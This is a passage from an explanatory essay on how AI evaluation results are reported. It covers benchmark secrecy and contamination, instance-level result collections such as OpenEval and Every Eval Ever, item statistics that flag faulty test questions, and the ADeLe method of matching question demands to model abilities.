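Outsiders need to see the questions to judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to. For example, someone had to look at the pictures to find out that the image classifier relied on watermarks. Secret tests can therefore meet much of the demand for instance-level results, but not for full scrutiny.

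Jiang and colleagues argue that secrecy also makes contamination harder to prevent and detect. If developers know which questions are in a benchmark, they can remove them from their training data, and outsiders can look for signs that they didn't. This works best with developers who want to avoid contamination, since a careless or dishonest one would still benefit from having the questions. Jiang and colleagues accept that suspicious patterns in a model's answers call for investigation but don't prove contamination by themselves.

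"Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI" also proposes compromises. Test designers could limit access to registered researchers, or publish part of a test and keep the rest hidden. A model that scored 90% on the public questions and 70% on equally difficult hidden ones would probably have seen some of the public ones before. Designers could also release all the questions after a fixed delay, such as one round of evaluation.

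Jiang and colleagues believe the benefits of openness outweigh the risks if such safeguards are in place, but acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well the safeguards work in practice. Delayed release seems the most promising for tests that will soon stop being useful anyway, since their designers lose little by publishing the questions. It is less useful to someone choosing a model now, because the developer may have replaced that model by the time the questions appear.

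## What was built after the paper

Early coverage of the *Science* article mostly relayed its authors' views, as in Burnell's interview with VentureBeat and Mitchell's suggestion that regulatory approval might come next. There seems to be no published rebuttal. By 2026 researchers were citing the article as a standard for reporting results. The most serious challenge to its advice came from a team that includes four of its authors and argues that breakdowns by topic aren't enough.

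### Two public collections

The four guidelines call for researchers to publish their results but do not specify a format, so anyone who wants to combine results from several groups has to convert the files first. Two projects tried to fix this in 2026.

Jiang and colleagues built the first, OpenEval, to support their argument in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 instances. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. The current version of the paper doesn't cite the *Science* article and argues mainly from psychometrics, the science of designing educational and psychological tests. But Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia worked on both OpenEval and ADeLe, the project by the four *Science* authors and their colleagues.

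Each OpenEval record describes one instance. It gives the original question, the reference answers, the benchmark's name and version, and a list of responses. Each response comes with the model's name and settings, the exact prompt, and one or more scores. The question and the prompt have separate fields because harnesses often wrap the same question in different instructions, which can change the model's answer.

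Batzner and colleagues built the second collection, Every Eval Ever. None of them co-wrote the *Science* article, but they cite it to support the point that explaining why scores differ often requires results on each instance. Their collection covers far more models and benchmarks than the first, mostly in less detail. By May 2026 it had over 200,000 aggregate results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

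Every test run gets a file that records who ran it, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to read the score. A score of 0.31, for example, is good on a measure of toxic language but poor on a coding test. An optional second file holds the instance-level results, with one line per instance. For an AI agent, it can include the full sequence of messages and tool calls, the kind of trace that Burnell and colleagues wanted developers to release.

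The collection keeps conflicting results side by side. It includes both of the LLaMA 65B scores mentioned earlier, which are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Each record lists the harness used, which was HELM for the higher score and lm-eval-harness for the lower. The maintainers don't decide which score is correct.

Batzner and colleagues do not report what share of their records include the optional file. It is probably small, since 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and papers usually report only averages. The service or platform that ran the model is also missing from 98% of rows. The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, appears in only 23% of rows on average across the 31 source formats.

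Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning every test in the collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which they present as a saving for anyone who reuses the data. But anyone who needs results on individual questions would still have to pay for a new run if the optional file containing them is missing.

### Finding faults in the tests

To see what the detailed files are useful for, Batzner and colleagues reran three small language models on fourteen HELM benchmarks. They compared the new scores with HELM's published scores, question by question.

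Two runs of a benchmark about matching product listings each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but they had no questions in common, so there was nothing to compare. A newer version of a widely used software library had put the rows in a different order before the evaluation harness drew its sample. Anyone who matched the questions by ID number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing. Every Eval Ever avoids this by matching on the text of the prompt and the correct answer.

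On a reasoning benchmark, the published records showed a model called Pythia giving empty answers and scoring zero. Pythia had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which the evaluation harness, HELM, treated as a signal to stop. In the rerun, its scores were low but above zero. The average alone would have suggested that the model couldn't do the task at all. The instance-level file showed only that the answers were empty, so the researchers had to search HELM's logs and source code to find the cause.

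Jiang and colleagues looked for faults in the questions themselves. They calculated two standard statistics for each question:

- **Difficulty** is the average score across models, as a share of the maximum. A higher number means an easier question.
- **Discrimination** is the correlation, across models, between the score on that question and the total score on all the others. It should be clearly positive, because models that do well on the rest of a test should also tend to do well on any one question.

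Across 567 MMLU questions answered by 66 older models, discrimination, which measures how well a question separates strong models from weak ones, was 0.84 on one question but close to zero or negative on others. The hardest questions were the most suspicious. On 144 of them, the models were right less than 20% of the time, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Their average discrimination was −0.02, so strong models did no better on them than weak ones.

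A wrong answer key, ambiguous wording, or a trick that misleads strong and weak models alike could produce this pattern. The statistics only identify questions for someone to inspect. With 66 models, a single correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.24, so a weak correlation on any one question could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the average over 144 questions.

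MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, had fewer questions that were poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones, as its designers intended. But many of its questions had already become easy. In a sample of 1,000 questions, 373 had an average score of at least 80% across 72 newer models. Another 22 could not distinguish between the models because every model got the same score.

Jiang and colleagues grouped the questions in bAbI Task 15, a test of simple deduction, by which models tended to get them right. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. If the test measured only deduction, the grouping should not have depended on which animal was the answer. Some models may have been more inclined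 to name certain animals.

Few researchers would have thought to annotate the questions by animal in advance. This is a good reason to release results even without annotations, as the *Science* article recommends. Jiang and colleagues call the finding a sign of potential misalignment between the test and its purpose, and confirming it would require a new set of questions.

When the researchers applied a similar method to MMLU-Pro, the main differences between models seemed to follow kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation or recall of facts, more than school subjects. Two physics questions could belong to different groups, so a breakdown by subject may combine questions that test different abilities. This evidence is more tentative because GPT-5 proposed the descriptions of the groups and the researchers then revised them.

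### Matching demands to abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to breakdowns in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature* in April. Their method is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Burden, Cheke, Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed are among the 26 authors. The team cites the *Science* article and released its own instance-level results to comply with it.

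They objected to ordinary breakdowns because each figure still depends on how hard the questions are. A model that scores 70% on one set of logic questions isn't necessarily better at logic than a model that scores 50% on another set. They wanted to measure abilities on a scale that doesn't change with the test.

They therefore rated every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, but they don't require better arithmetic.

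The ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5+. Each step up is supposed to mean that about a tenth as many people could answer the question. The researchers have not yet calibrated this rule of thumb by testing people.

A model's ability score on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. The score is estimated from the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, by plotting the model's success rate at each level and fitting an S-shaped curve. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences, with an accuracy of 62% on the questions used. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would reduce its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3.

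A toy example from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same name, shows how the matching works:

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Level the question demands | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The model will probably fail because the question demands level 4 on the second ability and the model is only at level 2. Its average ability (2.25) is well above the average demand (1.25), but strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in another.

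Comparing a model's abilities with the demands of each question also helps explain why results differ across benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning. One small DeepSeek model had ability scores between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, demands levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% of the questions right. On the hard version of OlymMATH, an olympiad-level test, the demands are around 4 or 5, and it got 13.3%. It scored 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH but 59.1% on GPQA, a science test that demands less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower GPQA score to the scientific knowledge that the test also requires.

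None of the 20 benchmarks the researchers rated met their criteria for measuring what its designers claimed and nothing else. To pass, a benchmark had to place a wide range of demands on the abilities it claimed to test and low demands on all others. MedCalcBench, which is supposed to test medical calculation, depended largely on finding the relevant details in the text. The researchers chose the cut-offs themselves, so the exact tally matters less than the mismatches between what individual benchmarks claimed to test and what they tested.

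### How well the predictions work

The 2022 study of the Animal-AI Olympics had predicted results only within a single competition. In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on each language model's results to predict that language model's success on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training data.

Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a question the model got right received a higher predicted probability of success than a question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question. They compared their method with two alternatives that used the text of each question. One was a LLaMA language model trained to predict success, and the other used a simpler numerical summary of the words.

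| What was new | ADeLe | LLaMA | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.84 | about the same | not compared here |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | fell further | fell further |

ADeLe's advantage over the average score is large, which strongly supports Burnell and colleagues' claim that detailed results help predict performance. Its advantage over LLaMA is small on new tasks, but it did better on calibration, which measures whether events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Its typical calibration error on new questions was 1 percentage point, compared with 4 for LLaMA. ADeLe also takes much less computation to train once the questions have ratings, and a person can see which demand led it to predict failure.

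An AUROC of 0.75 means the method puts a success and a failure in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. That could help a company decide which of several models should handle a question, but it would not be enough to approve a model for medical diagnosis.

### The limits of ADeLe

The method depends on a language model, GPT-4o, to rate the questions. Human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so one person would need between 2,900 and 5,800 hours to rate all 16,108 questions on all 18 scales. Automation removes much of the labour that Burnell and colleagues counted as a drawback of breakdowns, but it introduces errors that may be hard to spot.

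Five of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings on a sample of 900 questions. After they discussed their disagreements, their average agreement with GPT-4o was 0.86, on an index where anything over 0.7 usually counts as good. However, they weren't independent of the project, and some questions were beyond their expertise. DeepSeek-V3 did nearly as well as GPT-4o, so the method doesn't depend on one model. A much smaller LLaMA model gave less reliable ratings and worse predictions.

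GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and the most predictable of them. This may be partly because of how Zhou and colleagues built the test. They used GPT-4o to remove questions that looked faulty, then dropped others when two AI graders disagreed on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. In all, they discarded about 27% of the original questions. Real users ask plenty of ambiguous questions, so predictions may be less accurate in ordinary use.

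The tested models, which include GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are old by the standards of late 2026, but the scales sometimes didn't go high enough even for them. The best models still answered a fair share of level 5 questions correctly, and the collection had few questions that hard. Measuring newer models properly would probably require higher levels and harder questions.

ADeLe also covers only text, and it predicts whether a model will answer correctly, not whether it will behave safely. One of the paper's secondary authors is especially hopeful about extending ADeLe to "propensities", meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, according to the blog post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*. That extension would matter more for safety than better predictions of exam answers, but it is still a plan.

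### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance has been less ambitious about releasing data. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is Canada's post in a series by members of the AAIMES Network, an international group of government bodies that work on AI testing. The post doesn't mention the *Science* article. It recommends that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

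The AAIMES Network asks for better summaries of evaluation results. It says evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default, but it does not ask them to release instance-level results or break down performance by group. A developer could follow the advice fully without revealing which questions its model got wrong.

In one of the network's examples, one model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87. Their margins of error overlap, so the second may not be better. Evaluators should report those margins, but when both models have taken the same test, the instance-level results can show much more.

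Suppose the test had 200 questions and the models scored 83% and 87%, or 166 and 174 right answers. Their margins of error would overlap. If the second model got everything right that the first did, plus eight more, all eight disagreements would favour it. Two equally good models that disagreed on eight questions would produce a split that one-sided less than 1% of the time. The models would also get the same scores if the first got 16 questions right that the second missed, and the second got 24 right that the first missed, but then the gap could easily be chance.

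The network is also more cautious than the *Science* article about publishing test questions. It recommends keeping some of them secret, and warns that this will substantially reduce contamination only if the proportion is large. It advises against publishing dangerous material, such as questions about weapons or methods for getting around a model's safeguards. Governments and other trusted organisations could receive more sensitive information under suitable controls, and developers could receive detailed findings about their own systems. Instance-level results, even from secret tests, could easily be shared this way, but the network doesn't propose sharing them.
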